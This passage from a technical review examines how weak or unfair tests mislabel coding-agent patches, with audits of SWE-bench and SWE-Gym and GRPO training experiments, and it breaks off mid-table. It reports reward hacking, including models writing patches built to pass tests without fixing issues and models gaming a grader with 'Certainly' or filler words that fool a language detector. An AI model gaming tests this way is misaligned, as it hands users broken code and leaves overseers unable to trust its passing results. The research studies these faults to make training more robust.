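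A learned verifier gives graded scores, so it could pick a wrong patch more or less often than one time in five. It would do so more often if it had learned to give higher scores to shallow fixes. With the two invented patches above, it would pick the partial fix whenever the agent had written one, and the more patches an agent writes, the more likely it is that one of them is the partial fix.

Correct programs and false passes sometimes look different. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, false passes followed requested naming conventions and other style rules less closely. A verifier could learn to use such signs to detect false passes if its labels separated the two groups, but under the original tests both are labelled YES. The experiments used exercises of one short function each, and the signs may be weaker in patches to large projects.

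### Why the verifier's own score hides the fault

Pan et al. and Jain et al. evaluated their verifiers by the solve rate on SWE-bench Verified, and Hu and Chong evaluated theirs by agreement with unit-test results. All three evaluations used the same kind of tests that had produced the verifiers' training labels.

In the earlier example of 100 patches, 54 are correct and pass, 6 are correct and fail, 10 are wrong and pass, and 30 are wrong and fail. An ideal judge would approve the 60 correct patches and reject the other 40. Measured against the test results, this judge makes 16 mistakes, because it rejects the 10 wrong patches that pass and approves the 6 correct patches that fail.

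| | Agrees with the tests | Is right about the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge of correctness | 84% | 100% |
| Perfect predictor of test results | 100% | 84% |

A verifier with a measured accuracy of 90% may therefore be a worse judge of patches than one with 84%. Researchers can detect this only by comparing the verifier with something other than the tests it learned from. Stroebl and colleagues likewise note that their own results would have disappeared if they had used the original tests both to choose programs and to grade them.

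ExecCritic's training reward favours tests that repeat the official hidden tests' mistakes. Tao and colleagues train one agent to write tests that another agent uses to revise its patch. During training, they run each new test on up to eight candidate patches already labelled by the official tests. The new test earns the full reward of 1 only if it fails on the old code, passes on the gold patch and agrees with every label. Suppose that four candidates are labelled correct, though one of them is a false pass, and the other four are wrong. A new test that exposes the false pass accepts three of the four patches labelled correct and rejects all four wrong ones. Its average accuracy on the two groups is 87.5%, which earns a reward of 0.5, whereas a test with the same gap as the official ones would earn 1. The results suggest that this does not ruin the method. The two trained agents together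 solved 72.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.2% for the untrained repair agent working without tests, although these scores were also based on hidden tests.

SWEPatchTest, Lu and colleagues' benchmark of generated tests, has the same weakness, because the labels on its 27,749 "correct" and 54,830 "incorrect" patches come from the official tests. Before collecting patches, however, they used a language model's audit and a manual review of its results to remove tasks whose tests looked too weak or too tied to one implementation, so the labels are probably better than those of the unfiltered benchmarks.

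Even so, some labels are open to dispute. One task concerns Caddy, a web server that failed to start when a user listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that ignores the order of the addresses. The official tests check the order, so the benchmark counted the model as having accepted an incorrect patch. But the issue does not specify an order, so the patch may have been correct. The model's test was also stricter than the official tests in one way, because it required an error for an empty list of addresses, which is not in the issue.

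Label errors may also affect the benchmark's averages. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted 79% of the patches labelled correct on tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, but 34% on tasks from DeepSWE. Lu and colleagues count every rejection of a patch labelled correct as a failure of the generated tests. But Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE patches in their audit. If all those rejections were right and SWEPatchTest's DeepSWE patches are similar, even a perfect set of tests would accept only 56.5% of the DeepSWE patches labelled correct.

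### How many of the labels are wrong?

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, audited several of the collections that supply these labels, in part to see whether their tests would accept wrong patches. Language models wrote patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue, and Rajan ran those that passed on the same inputs as the gold patch to compare their behavior. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%) accepted at least one that behaved differently from the gold patch. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share averaged 57.8% over three runs. On R2E-Gym, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks accepted such a patch. An earlier version of the paper reported 28.6% instead of 22.4%, but three of the 14 tasks it counted turned out to accept only the developers' own fix.

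These figures are shares of tasks under deliberate attack, so they don't measure how often labels are wrong. All 49 tasks come from astropy and Django. A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch may still be correct, and with Sonnet 5.5, the difference appeared on an input mentioned in the issue for only 21.8% of the tasks.

Rajan also looked at 134 public SWE-bench submissions to see whether agents benefited from the weak tests. The agents passed the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had broken in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar estimated difficulty. This is mostly because the weak tasks can be passed at all, while the others have tests that reject correct and incorrect patches alike. Sonnet 5.5 passed only 32 of the 49 tasks by any means, including all 28, and using all 32 in place of the 28 gives almost the same gap, 27.1 points. After pooling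 three runs, Rajan still found a higher pass rate on the weak tasks than on randomly chosen passable ones (p = 0.014), and describes the effect as real but modest.

The most relevant figures for verifiers come from Rajan's study of test-passing trajectories that others had released as training data. The trajectories came from SWE-smith, which creates tasks by inserting bugs into working code, and Open-SWE-Traces, Nvidia's collection of agent runs. Rajan compared each patch's behaviour with that of the reference fix. Language models then judged whether a difference on a case described in the issue made the patch wrong.

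| Source of the trajectories | Passing trajectories checked | Differ on a case in the issue | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 169 (19.4%) | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 81 (16.7%) | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | – | 9 (2.3%) |

No person labelled any of these cases. Three reviews by models gave SWE-smith shares ranging from 6.4% to 10.5%, so the estimate depends partly on the judge. The comparison can also miss faults.

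The R2E-Gym row comes from trajectories that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced and that Jain and colleagues used to train their coding agent. Their verifier learned from trajectories of this kind and from runs by their own 32-billion-parameter agent, which was weaker, so its passing runs probably included more false passes. For SWE-Gym, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts false passes at 26.1% of the distinct passing patches from a small model. If the true share for the SWE-Gym verifier is between 2.3% and 26.1%, then 30 to 344 of its 1,318 YES labels are wrong. SWE-ABS rejected 19.78% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, which is also within this range.

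Much of this spread comes from different standards for calling a patch wrong. Rajan also checked 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from five leading models. Of these, 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the instructions, close to the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues rejected. But two models agreed that the patch was wrong in only 47 of the 542 cases, and a stricter review confirmed just 12, or 0.9% of all the patches checked. The two audits used different patches, so the similar rates may be partly luck. Still, the audits seem to differ less in how often patches behaved differently than in which differences counted as errors. Anyone relabeling a verifier's training data would have to decide which differences count before writing more tests.

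### An effect nobody has measured

No published study appears to have re-scored one of these verifiers against strengthened tests or human judgements of patches, so the size of the distortion is unmeasured. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, compares a model's verdicts with human annotations, but that model judges whether training tasks are sound rather than whether patches are correct.

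For the early verifiers, failure to predict test results probably mattered more than errors in the tests. The SWE-Gym verifier reached a solve rate of 32.0% with 16 attempts, 10.8 points below the 42.8% that a perfect predictor of test results would have reached with the same attempts. If a fifth of the verifier's successful picks were false passes, they would account for 6.4 points of its 32.0%. A verifier that predicts test results better can close the 10.8-point gap without reducing the points that come from false passes.

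Researchers already have much of what they need to measure the effect. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) tested its verifier on 1,340 patches that four agents had submitted to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, about half of them labelled correct. SWE-ABS has strengthened the tests for many of that benchmark's 500 tasks, so researchers could regrade the patches with the stronger tests and check whether verifiers still rank in the same order. Zhang and colleagues offer 484 confirmed false passes from SWE-Gym as a benchmark for verifiers.

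A verifier may give a false pass a high score because it was trained on bad labels, or because the fault is hard to see, which could also be why the developers wrote no test for it. To tell which, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once on the original labels and once on corrected ones, and compare how often each version approves the false passes.

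## A controlled experiment: training small models on weak and on strengthened tests

Developers can also reward a coding model directly when its programs pass tests, without a learned verifier. A false pass then makes the model more likely to write that wrong program again, so errors in the tests could compound during training. In the audit, Rajan called for an experiment to check this by training on weak tests and on repaired ones, with everything else kept the same. Chuyifei Zhang published such an experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, in July 2026, using small models and short programs.

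### How GRPO turns test results into training

Zhang used *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. Some older methods train a second model, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, by comparing several answers to the same task:

1. The model writes a group of programs for one task, often eight.
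2. Each program earns a reward *r*, for example 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Each program gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation: A = (r − mean) / std.
4. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose that three of the eight programs are correct and five are wrong, and that one of the wrong ones passes the weak tests.

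| | Advantage with accurate tests | Advantage with weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct programs | +1.29 | +1.00 |
| The false pass | −0.77 | +1.00 |
| Four other wrong programs | −0.77 | −1.00 |

With weak tests, training encourages the false pass exactly as much as the correct programs, and encourages the correct ones less than it should.

If all eight rewards are equal, each one equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls this a silent group, and the training method in *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and draws new ones. A group of eight wrong programs should be silent, but if one of them passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and training encourages only that wrong program. A false pass can also make a group silent when it shouldn't be. If seven programs are correct and the eighth is a false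 pass, nothing discourages the eighth, whereas accurate tests would have given it an advantage of −2.65.

### Random and persistent errors

Much of the research on faulty rewards assumes *random* errors, drawn anew at each attempt. Suppose a wrong program passes 25% of the time and a correct one fails 10%. Over many attempts, the correct program earns an average reward of 0.90 and the wrong one 0.25, so training can still favor the correct one.

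Hidden tests usually make *persistent* errors, so a wrong program that passes once will earn 1 on every attempt.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO. Their central quantity is the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of wrong programs that pass. In the notation used for solve rates, with *a* as the false-pass rate and *b* as the false-fail rate, this is

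J = (1 − b) − a

On average, a correct program's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong programs become rarer during training. If J is zero, their share drifts at random, and if J is negative, they become more common. The theory predicts that as long as J is positive, errors in the rewards slow training but don't change its final result.

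Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the test results. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
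| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up. In the two rows where J is 0.3, false passes did more harm than false fails. The formula suggests this is because, when most programs are wrong, a high false-pass rate rewards many of them and raises σ, which shrinks every advantage. At the starting solve rate, J/σ is about 1.56 with only false fails and 0.68 with only false passes.

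However, J can be high over all programs and still hide a persistent error. A correct program and a persistent false pass both pass every time, so training rewards them equally. Rad and colleagues also derive that, among correct solutions, the one the model writes most often at the start eventually replaces the others. By the same reasoning, if a persistent false pass is the passing answer the model writes most often for a task at the start, long enough training should make it even more common.

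Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error training can tolerate. Zhang cites them for a tolerance of up to 15%. In the current version of their paper, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with up to 20% of the results flipped scored within 1 point of the same model trained without errors. At 30%, it lost about 2 points. Given the uncertainty, the loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points, and they don't claim a general threshold.

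The main experiment also used a fairly mild kind of error, since each flip reversed the results of a whole group of programs. This reverses every advantage in the group, so at a 20% error rate the average signal still points the right way at 60% of its strength. At a 10% error rate, flipping the results of individual programs gave a final score 2 points lower than flipping whole groups.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted test results. The judges' errors are less random. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 70.4% and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. These were single runs.

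### When a persistent error pays on every task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues deliberately built persistent errors into a grader. Their models added and subtracted decimals, so the grader could always be compared with an exact check.

Persistently marking correct answers as wrong only delayed learning. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another inserted repetitive words that kept the language detector from identifying its answers as English. Both then improved at arithmetic.

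False passes did lasting damage. When the grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the models learned to give close answers. By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers passed, almost every group of answers gave no training signal, and progress stalled. In another run, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model began its answers with that word and kept reasoning mostly correctly, but its accuracy levelled off below what it reached with an error-free grader. When the accepted word was "python", the model began to write imitation Python code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

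The grader's initial error rate did not predict the outcome of training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the grader accepted, so that only those on one side of the correct answer passed. This grader made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### The same 250 tasks with two sets of tests

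Zhang's experiment uses errors already present in a real set of tests. MBPP's short Python exercises have about three tests each, and the EvalPlus project has added about 105 more per exercise. Zhang trained one copy of a model with the original tests and another with the added tests. Both copies trained on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps, with groups of eight. Zhang trained each version five times, using different random seeds.

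The added tests replaced the original ones, so the second copy could earn a reward for a program that failed an original test. This happened in only 1.4% of its rewarded attempts.

The main results come from Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion parameters). Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). Zhang *preregistered* the main analyses, fixing them in writing before seeing the data. Other results, which Zhang labels exploratory, are weaker evidence because the choice of analysis could have depended on the data.

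Zhang measured ability on 292 exercises that neither copy had trained on, always grading with the added tests. The copy trained on added tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher. Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss, and the upper confidence bound on the gap was 0.75 points.

That bound is large relative to the benefit of training, which raised the scores by only about 2 points on average. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain.

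The training rewards differed much more. The copy trained on the original tests earned a reward on 58.8% of its attempts, compared with 50.4% for the copy trained on the strengthened tests, a gap of 8.37 points. Anyone tracking only reward would have thought the first copy was clearly better.

### How many of the rewarded programs were wrong

The first copy made 2,821 attempts that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. Zhang's paper describes these as 8.82% of the copy's rewarded attempts, but the other figures imply that they were 8.82% of all attempts and about 15% of the rewarded ones.

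These are only apparent false passes, because the added tests have errors too. One exercise asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The reference solution has a bug, so 48 of the 102 added tests have the wrong expected answer. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0 instead of 1. On another exercise, many programs were correct but too slow for the added tests' large inputs.

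Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 programs by written rules and found real bugs in 1,342 of them (47.57%). The buggy programs made up about 7% of all rewarded attempts. The estimate depends heavily on the rules, which Zhang revised as more faulty tests were found. An earlier version gave a share of 68.84%. The share was 45.37% for DeepSeek-Coder and 62.78% for Llama, though Zhang audited the Llama programs less thoroughly.

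Roughly half of the 8.37-point gap therefore came from rewards for wrong programs. Much of the rest came from the added tests rejecting acceptable ones. The experiment compares weak tests with stronger but partly unfair ones, and the unfairness may have held back the second copy.

### Finding the weak tests before training

Before training, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each exercise and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the fraction that failed the added ones. This check takes little compute, and it predicted on which exercises apparent false passes would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean the exercises fell in exactly the same order). The correlations for the other two models were 0.81 and 0.70.

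On the 77 exercises the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were apparent false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the tests for 18 exercises would have removed about half of all apparent false passes. However, the check needs a second, stronger set of tests, which most training collections lack.

### Selecting old mistakes or learning new ones?

Zhang's exploratory evidence suggests that training kept rewarding mistakes the model already made, rather than teaching it to exploit gaps in its tests. Apparent false passes made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear upward trend. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

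Zhang also looked at 11 exercises on which the trained models kept producing the same wrong output. On nine of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' apparent false passes as among the trained models'. Five of the 11 exercises provide little evidence about real mistakes, because Zhang's audit had judged most of the failing programs on them not to be wrong. But the pattern also holds on five of the other six.

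GRPO partly explains this. A false pass and a correct program in the same group get the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the false pass. It favours false passes only when every passing program in a group is a false pass, which happened in about 12% of the Qwen groups with at least one passing program.

The model may also have had too few chances to learn from false passes. Zhang's counts imply that each step covered only two exercises, so a 400-step run visited each exercise about three times. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a single habit such as writing "Certainly" earned reward on every problem and was reinforced at every step, whereas a false pass on MBPP usually earns reward on only one exercise.

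A preregistered follow-up doubled the training to 800 steps for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, and again found no growth. The DeepSeek-Coder result is fairly strong evidence against growth over that period, but for Llama the experiment would have missed a four-percentage-point rise about 63% of the time. Even in 800 steps, the models trained on each exercise only about six times, which is too few to rule out the slow crowding-out that Rad and colleagues' equations predict.

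### Can stronger models spot their own false passes?

In a separate exploratory study, Zhang had two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, solve MBPP exercises and then judge their own solutions without running them. The score is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen good program above a randomly chosen false pass, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Programs judged | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiMo-v2.5-Pro |
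|---|---|---|
| Small model's | 0.894 | 0.786 |
| Its own | 0.617 | 0.639 |
| The other large model's | 0.591 | 0.592 |

Both judges did poorly on their own false passes and no better on each other's, so the difficulty seems to come from the programs rather than from a bias towards their own work. GPT-5.6 did better, scoring about 0.75 on the large models' programs, but this was well below its 0.959 on the small model's.

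Stronger models may make subtler mistakes. But on 47 of the 65 exercises where DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a false pass, every solution that passed the original tests failed the added ones. A faulty added test would produce this pattern too, so some of these "false passes" may be correct programs that a good judge should approve.

### Longer programs may give a different answer

Zhang limits the conclusions to small models, short exercises and brief training. Programs of a few lines leave little room for partial fixes. If the same kind of partial fix passes the tests on many tasks in larger projects, training could reinforce it far more often than any single MBPP mistake.

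Better tests also helped in other training experiments. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that using about 200 varied tests per programming-contest problem reduced false passes and made training more effective. On real repositories, a model in *Arctic-SWE* scored 59.1 after 200 training steps with strengthened tests, while training on the original tests produced no score above 55.5 in 350 steps.

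## SWE-Gym audited: which label errors change the agent that is trained

The MBPP experiment used programs of a few lines, but agents train on tasks from large projects. In November 2026, a different team, Zhang and colleagues, measured false passes and false fails in SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 training tasks from Pan and colleagues. They then trained copies of one model on audited and unaudited tasks and compared the results.

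### A patch to demonstrate every fault

The team started with the 2,265 tasks that were usable and not duplicates. After they removed those with broken environments, defective gold patches or misleading issues, 2,001 were left. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then looked for tests that reject correct patches:

1. Both models read every *assertion* in the fail-to-pass tests. An assertion is a single check, such as a line requiring two values to be equal. The models see the issue, the gold patch and the surrounding code, but not how often any agent has solved the task.
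2. If neither model thinks that an assertion could reject a correct patch, the task passes this part of the audit.
3. If either model objects to an assertion, each writes a *witness*, which is a patch that does what the issue asks but differs from the gold patch in the disputed detail. It then runs the tests on its witness.
4. If the models disagree or are unsure, each reviews the other's witness and they debate. This happened on 374 tasks, and the debate cleared 171 of them.
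5. The task counts as faulty if the tests reject a witness that its author still considers a reasonable reading of the issue.

This procedure flagged 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks (55%) as having a test that rejects some correct fix. Both models upheld the verdict on 963 of them, and only one did on the other 128. About half of the 1,091 tasks test behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. The 55% is a share of tasks, not of patches, as in OpenAI's audits.

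The team tried to repair many of the faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the task text. One of these tasks comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that developers can test their programs offline. According to the issue, removing a permission that doesn't exist should raise an error. The test also checks the exact error message, which the issue doesn't include. With the original text, the model that Zhang and colleagues later trained solved the task in none of eight attempts. After the team added the message to the text, the model solved the task in seven.

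The model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts at each of the 154 repaired tasks, while its results on 92 unchanged tasks stayed the same when the team measured them again. This is good evidence that the faults were real, although a repair can also make a task easier. In one case, the added sentence had to name the function that the test calls, which told the agent where the fix belonged. The team accepted 184 of 588 attempted repairs, discarded the other faulty tasks, and released the remaining 1,087 tasks as *SWE-Gym-Verified*.

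### How far people agreed with the models

Running a witness proves that the tests reject that patch, but deciding whether the patch is correct still takes judgement. On most faulty tasks, only the model that wrote a witness judged whether it was reasonable. Even a debate between models can leave the question open. In a task from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the issue reports a fault with arrays that have no dimensions, and the test also uses the plain number 5. One model argued that plain numbers were outside the issue, while the other argued that the issue's example used one.

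Two of the authors therefore labelled 105 items without AI help and without knowing the audit's verdicts.

| Items checked | Number | What the two people concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed assertions, never-solved tasks | 8 | Both found all 8 checked something unstated |
| Disputed assertions, sometimes-solved tasks | 37 | Both found 25 checked something unstated |
| Assertions from tasks that the audit kept | 30 | 3 and 1 checked something unstated |
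| Patches that the audit called false passes | 15 | 10 and 12 were wrong |
| Passing patches that the audit called correct | 15 | 1 and 1 were wrong |

"Never solved" here means the model passed in none of eight attempts, and "sometimes solved" means it passed in one to seven. The audit was less reliable on sometimes-solved tasks, where both people agreed with only 68% of its objections. Those tasks also had far more influence on training.

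*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) provides another, independent set of human labels. Two annotators compared each SWE-Gym issue with the pull request behind it and found a mismatch in 44.3% of the tasks. The most common mismatches were pull requests that did more than the issue asked (17.6%), tests that required exact wording or values missing from the issue (15.9%), and issues whose details emerged only in later discussion (14.0%). The paper also reports mismatches in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, including 14 of the 34 that none of 131 leaderboard agents had solved.

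Zhang and colleagues found a faulty test in 82% of the SWE-Gym tasks that these annotators had marked with one of the three common mismatches, and in 37% of the others. Some of the 37% may be mistakes by the AI models. But the annotators also had no obvious place to record one of the most familiar faults, because none of their main categories covers a test that calls a function whose name the task doesn't state.

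### Unsolved tasks are mostly faulty tasks

For training, the team used Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They drew 512 of SWE-Gym's original tasks, of which the model had never solved 77 and sometimes solved 435. The audit had discarded 57 of the 77 (74%) and 85 of the 435 (20%) for rejecting correct fixes. The contrast holds under other definitions of a faulty task:

| Which tasks count as faulty | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
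|---|---|---|
| Those discarded for rejecting correct fixes | 74% | 20% |
| Those and the ones later repaired | 83% | 28% |
| Discarded tasks on which both AI models agreed | 68% | 13% |
| Tasks marked by *PAIChecker*'s annotators, in a larger pool | 61% | 21% |

When this model never solves a task in this collection, unfair tests are a more likely explanation than difficulty, though developers often treat such tasks as too hard for their model. The percentages would change with a different model. A stronger one would solve more of the sound tasks, so faulty tasks would make up a higher share of those it never solves.

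### At least a quarter of passing patches?

To count false passes, the team collected 1,854 distinct passing patches that the untrained model had written for 512 audited tasks. Both AI models judged each patch from the issue and the code, without seeing the gold patch or the tests. A patch counted as a false pass only if both models judged it wrong and a script confirmed a fault. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the gold patch, but a different output on the patch being judged.

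This rule found 484 false passes, or 26.1% of the passing patches. Another 37.3% were undetermined, and both models called the rest correct.

A script that meets this condition shows that the agent changed behaviour the developers kept, as CodeStory's SymPy patch did with imaginary coordinates.

But the rule can't catch an incomplete fix. For example, a patch for SymPy's `kernS` repairs only the formula in the issue. On any other formula of that kind, the original code crashes and the gold patch works. Because the original code and the gold patch differ there, no script using such a formula can qualify, even though the patch is plainly wrong. The rule also misses a wrong patch if neither model writes a script that exposes it. Both models called another 172 patches wrong without a confirming script, and counting those would raise the share to 35.4%.

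However, 26.1% isn't a firm lower limit either. The two people checked 15 false passes, and one agreed with the audit on only 10 and the other on 12, so some of those patches may be defensible. The AI models also applied quite different standards. Claude judged 38% of the passing patches wrong, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged 59% wrong.

False passes made up between 19% and 36% of the passing patches at every level of difficulty, from tasks where one of the model's eight attempts passed to tasks where all eight did. Choosing tasks by difficulty would therefore do little to remove them.

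### Why most never-solved tasks teach the model nothing

GRPO, the training method from the MBPP experiment, learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all earn the same reward. A group with mixed rewards carries *gradient*, meaning that it changes the model. If each attempt passes independently with probability *p*, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The formula gives 99% when *p* is one half. On the 57 never-solved faulty tasks, 0.8% of attempts earned a reward during training, so the formula gives about 6%. In the three training runs on the original tasks, 21 of roughly 430 groups on these tasks, or about 5%, produced a gradient.

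| Original training tasks | Share of tasks | Share of groups that carried gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 57 faulty, never solved | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| 85 faulty, sometimes solved | 16.6% | 19.5% |
| 370 others | 72.3% | 79.6% |

Many developers drop tasks that the model never solves. Doing so here would save computing time and remove 40% of the faulty tasks, but only 4% of the gradient that came from faulty tasks.

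Rare successes on an otherwise unsolved task can also be misleading. Another moto issue asks for one function to return its results in pages. The hidden tests require the same of a second function, which the issue doesn't mention. In two of the training runs, the model made 40 attempts at this task, and 30 of them failed only the test of the second function. The one attempt that earned a reward was the only one that changed both functions, so training encouraged the model to do more than the issue asked.

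### A reward for the developers' exact words

The task pandas-53409 shows what an agent can learn from a faulty task that it sometimes solves. The pandas function `read_json` accepted either a file or text containing the data. The issue is a request to deprecate the text option, which means warning users that it will be removed, and to direct them to use a `StringIO` object instead. It doesn't specify the wording of the warning.

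The hidden test requires the developers' wording, including the sentence "To read from a literal string, wrap it in a 'StringIO' object." In one training group, all eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and earned the reward. Four failed only because they worded the warning differently. GRPO therefore made the developers' wording more likely and those four patches less likely, although all six may have done what the issue asked.

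The model most likely got the sentence from pandas code in its original training data. If so, the task rewards the kind of memory that OpenAI found when GPT-5.2 supplied an unstated parameter. Over six visits to the task in two runs, eight attempts earned a reward and 15 failed only this test. When the team removed the check on the wording, 11 of the 15 passed.

They also removed the disputed assertions from other tasks and retested the failed attempts. On the 20 sometimes-solved tasks where they could remove all the disputed assertions cleanly, 30% of the failed attempts then passed. At least one of these newly passing attempts appeared in 26 of the 49 groups that produced a gradient.

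In the other 23 groups, the disputed assertions did not change which attempts earned the reward. So while 19.5% of the groups that had a gradient came from faulty tasks, the faults may have distorted only about half of those, or a tenth of all groups with a gradient. This is a rough estimate from 20 tasks, and some of the attempts that passed without the assertions may still have been wrong.

### Training on audited tasks

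Zhang and colleagues compared four training sets of 512 tasks each:

- The *original* set has SWE-Gym's own issues and tests.
- The *filtered* set is the original one with its 77 never-solved tasks replaced by sometimes-solved ones.
- The *audited* set contains tasks from SWE-Gym-Verified, chosen to match the original set in difficulty.
- The *hardened* set is the audited one with extra tests against false passes.

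They trained the model three times on each set, with different random seeds. Each run lasted 80 steps and used each task two or three times. They measured solve rates on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from SWE-Bench Pro V2, none from a repository used in training. For each run, they tested the version of the model that did best on 100 other Verified tasks.

| Training set | Verified | Pro V2 | Average gain |
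|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Filtered | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |
| Hardened | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 points |

Training on the audited set beat training on the original by 2.4 points on Verified and 2.7 on Pro V2. On each benchmark alone, some original runs did better than some audited runs, but averaged over both benchmarks, every audited run gained more than every original run. If the two sets were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in 20, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

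The comparison was also fairly demanding because the original set already excluded defective pull requests and issues rated as too vague, and only 15% of its tasks were never solved, compared with 54% of the pool they came from. Training on unscreened SWE-Gym tasks might have given worse results.

The evidence against the pass-rate filter is weaker. One of the three filtered runs fell 5.7 points below the untrained model on Pro V2. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the original set, so the filter may help a little. The audited set's lead over it averaged 3.1 points and stayed above 1.5 whichever single run the team left out.

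The models trained on the original and audited tasks performed similarly early in training. On the separate 100 tasks, the model trained on original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the model trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%. The team picked the best version from each run, so the main table shows the model trained on original tasks near its peak and leaves out most of its decline.

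The gain may have come from removing misleading rewards. It may also have come from the audited set's never-solved tasks being hard but fair, so that the model could eventually solve some and learn from them. Those tasks accounted for 6.9% of the groups with gradient, compared with 2.6% for the original set's never-solved tasks. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also provides little evidence on whether repairing a task works as well as replacing it, because only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had repaired text.

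### Better tests, lower reward, same score

For the hardened set, the team turned the scripts that had exposed false passes into 493 new tests on 143 tasks. These tests caught 25% of the false passes in a random sample of passing patches that the model wrote during two of the audited runs. About half of the false passes were on tasks with no new tests.

Coverage was low because the team kept a test only if it accepted the gold patch and every other passing patch that the audit hadn't labeled a false pass. In one Pydantic task, five of the seven passing patches were false passes. The team wrote five tests for it but discarded four, mostly because they rejected patches that the two AI models disagreed about. The remaining test catches only one of the five false passes. This rule helps avoid penalizing correct patches, but many wrong patches still get full reward.

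On the 143 tasks with new tests, the model's training reward was about 13 points lower than in the audited runs. Stricter tests lower the reward even when the patches are the same. To measure this effect, the team applied the new tests to patches from two of the audited runs, and the reward fell by 13.2 and 14.5 points. The model trained with the new tests therefore passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than in those two runs, so it had hardly learned to avoid the mistakes these tests catch.

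Training on the hardened set gave scores 0.1 points lower on Verified and 1.1 points higher on Pro V2 than training on the audited set. Both differences are well within the variation between runs. This agrees with the MBPP experiment, in which stronger tests changed the reward much more than they changed the model's ability.

The benchmark scores also couldn't have shown a fall in false passes, because a wrong patch that passes the benchmark's tests counts as solved. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks and 15 of those patches are wrong. After better training, it still passes 60, but only 5 are wrong. The number of correct patches has risen from 45 to 55 with no change in the solve rate. Regrading the patches with strengthened tests, such as those from SWE-ABS, could reveal the improvement.

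### Two experiments with larger training sets

Two other papers report gains from better training tasks, using different designs.

| | Zhang and colleagues | *The Verification Horizon* | *Arctic-SWE*, task selection | *Arctic-SWE*, stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
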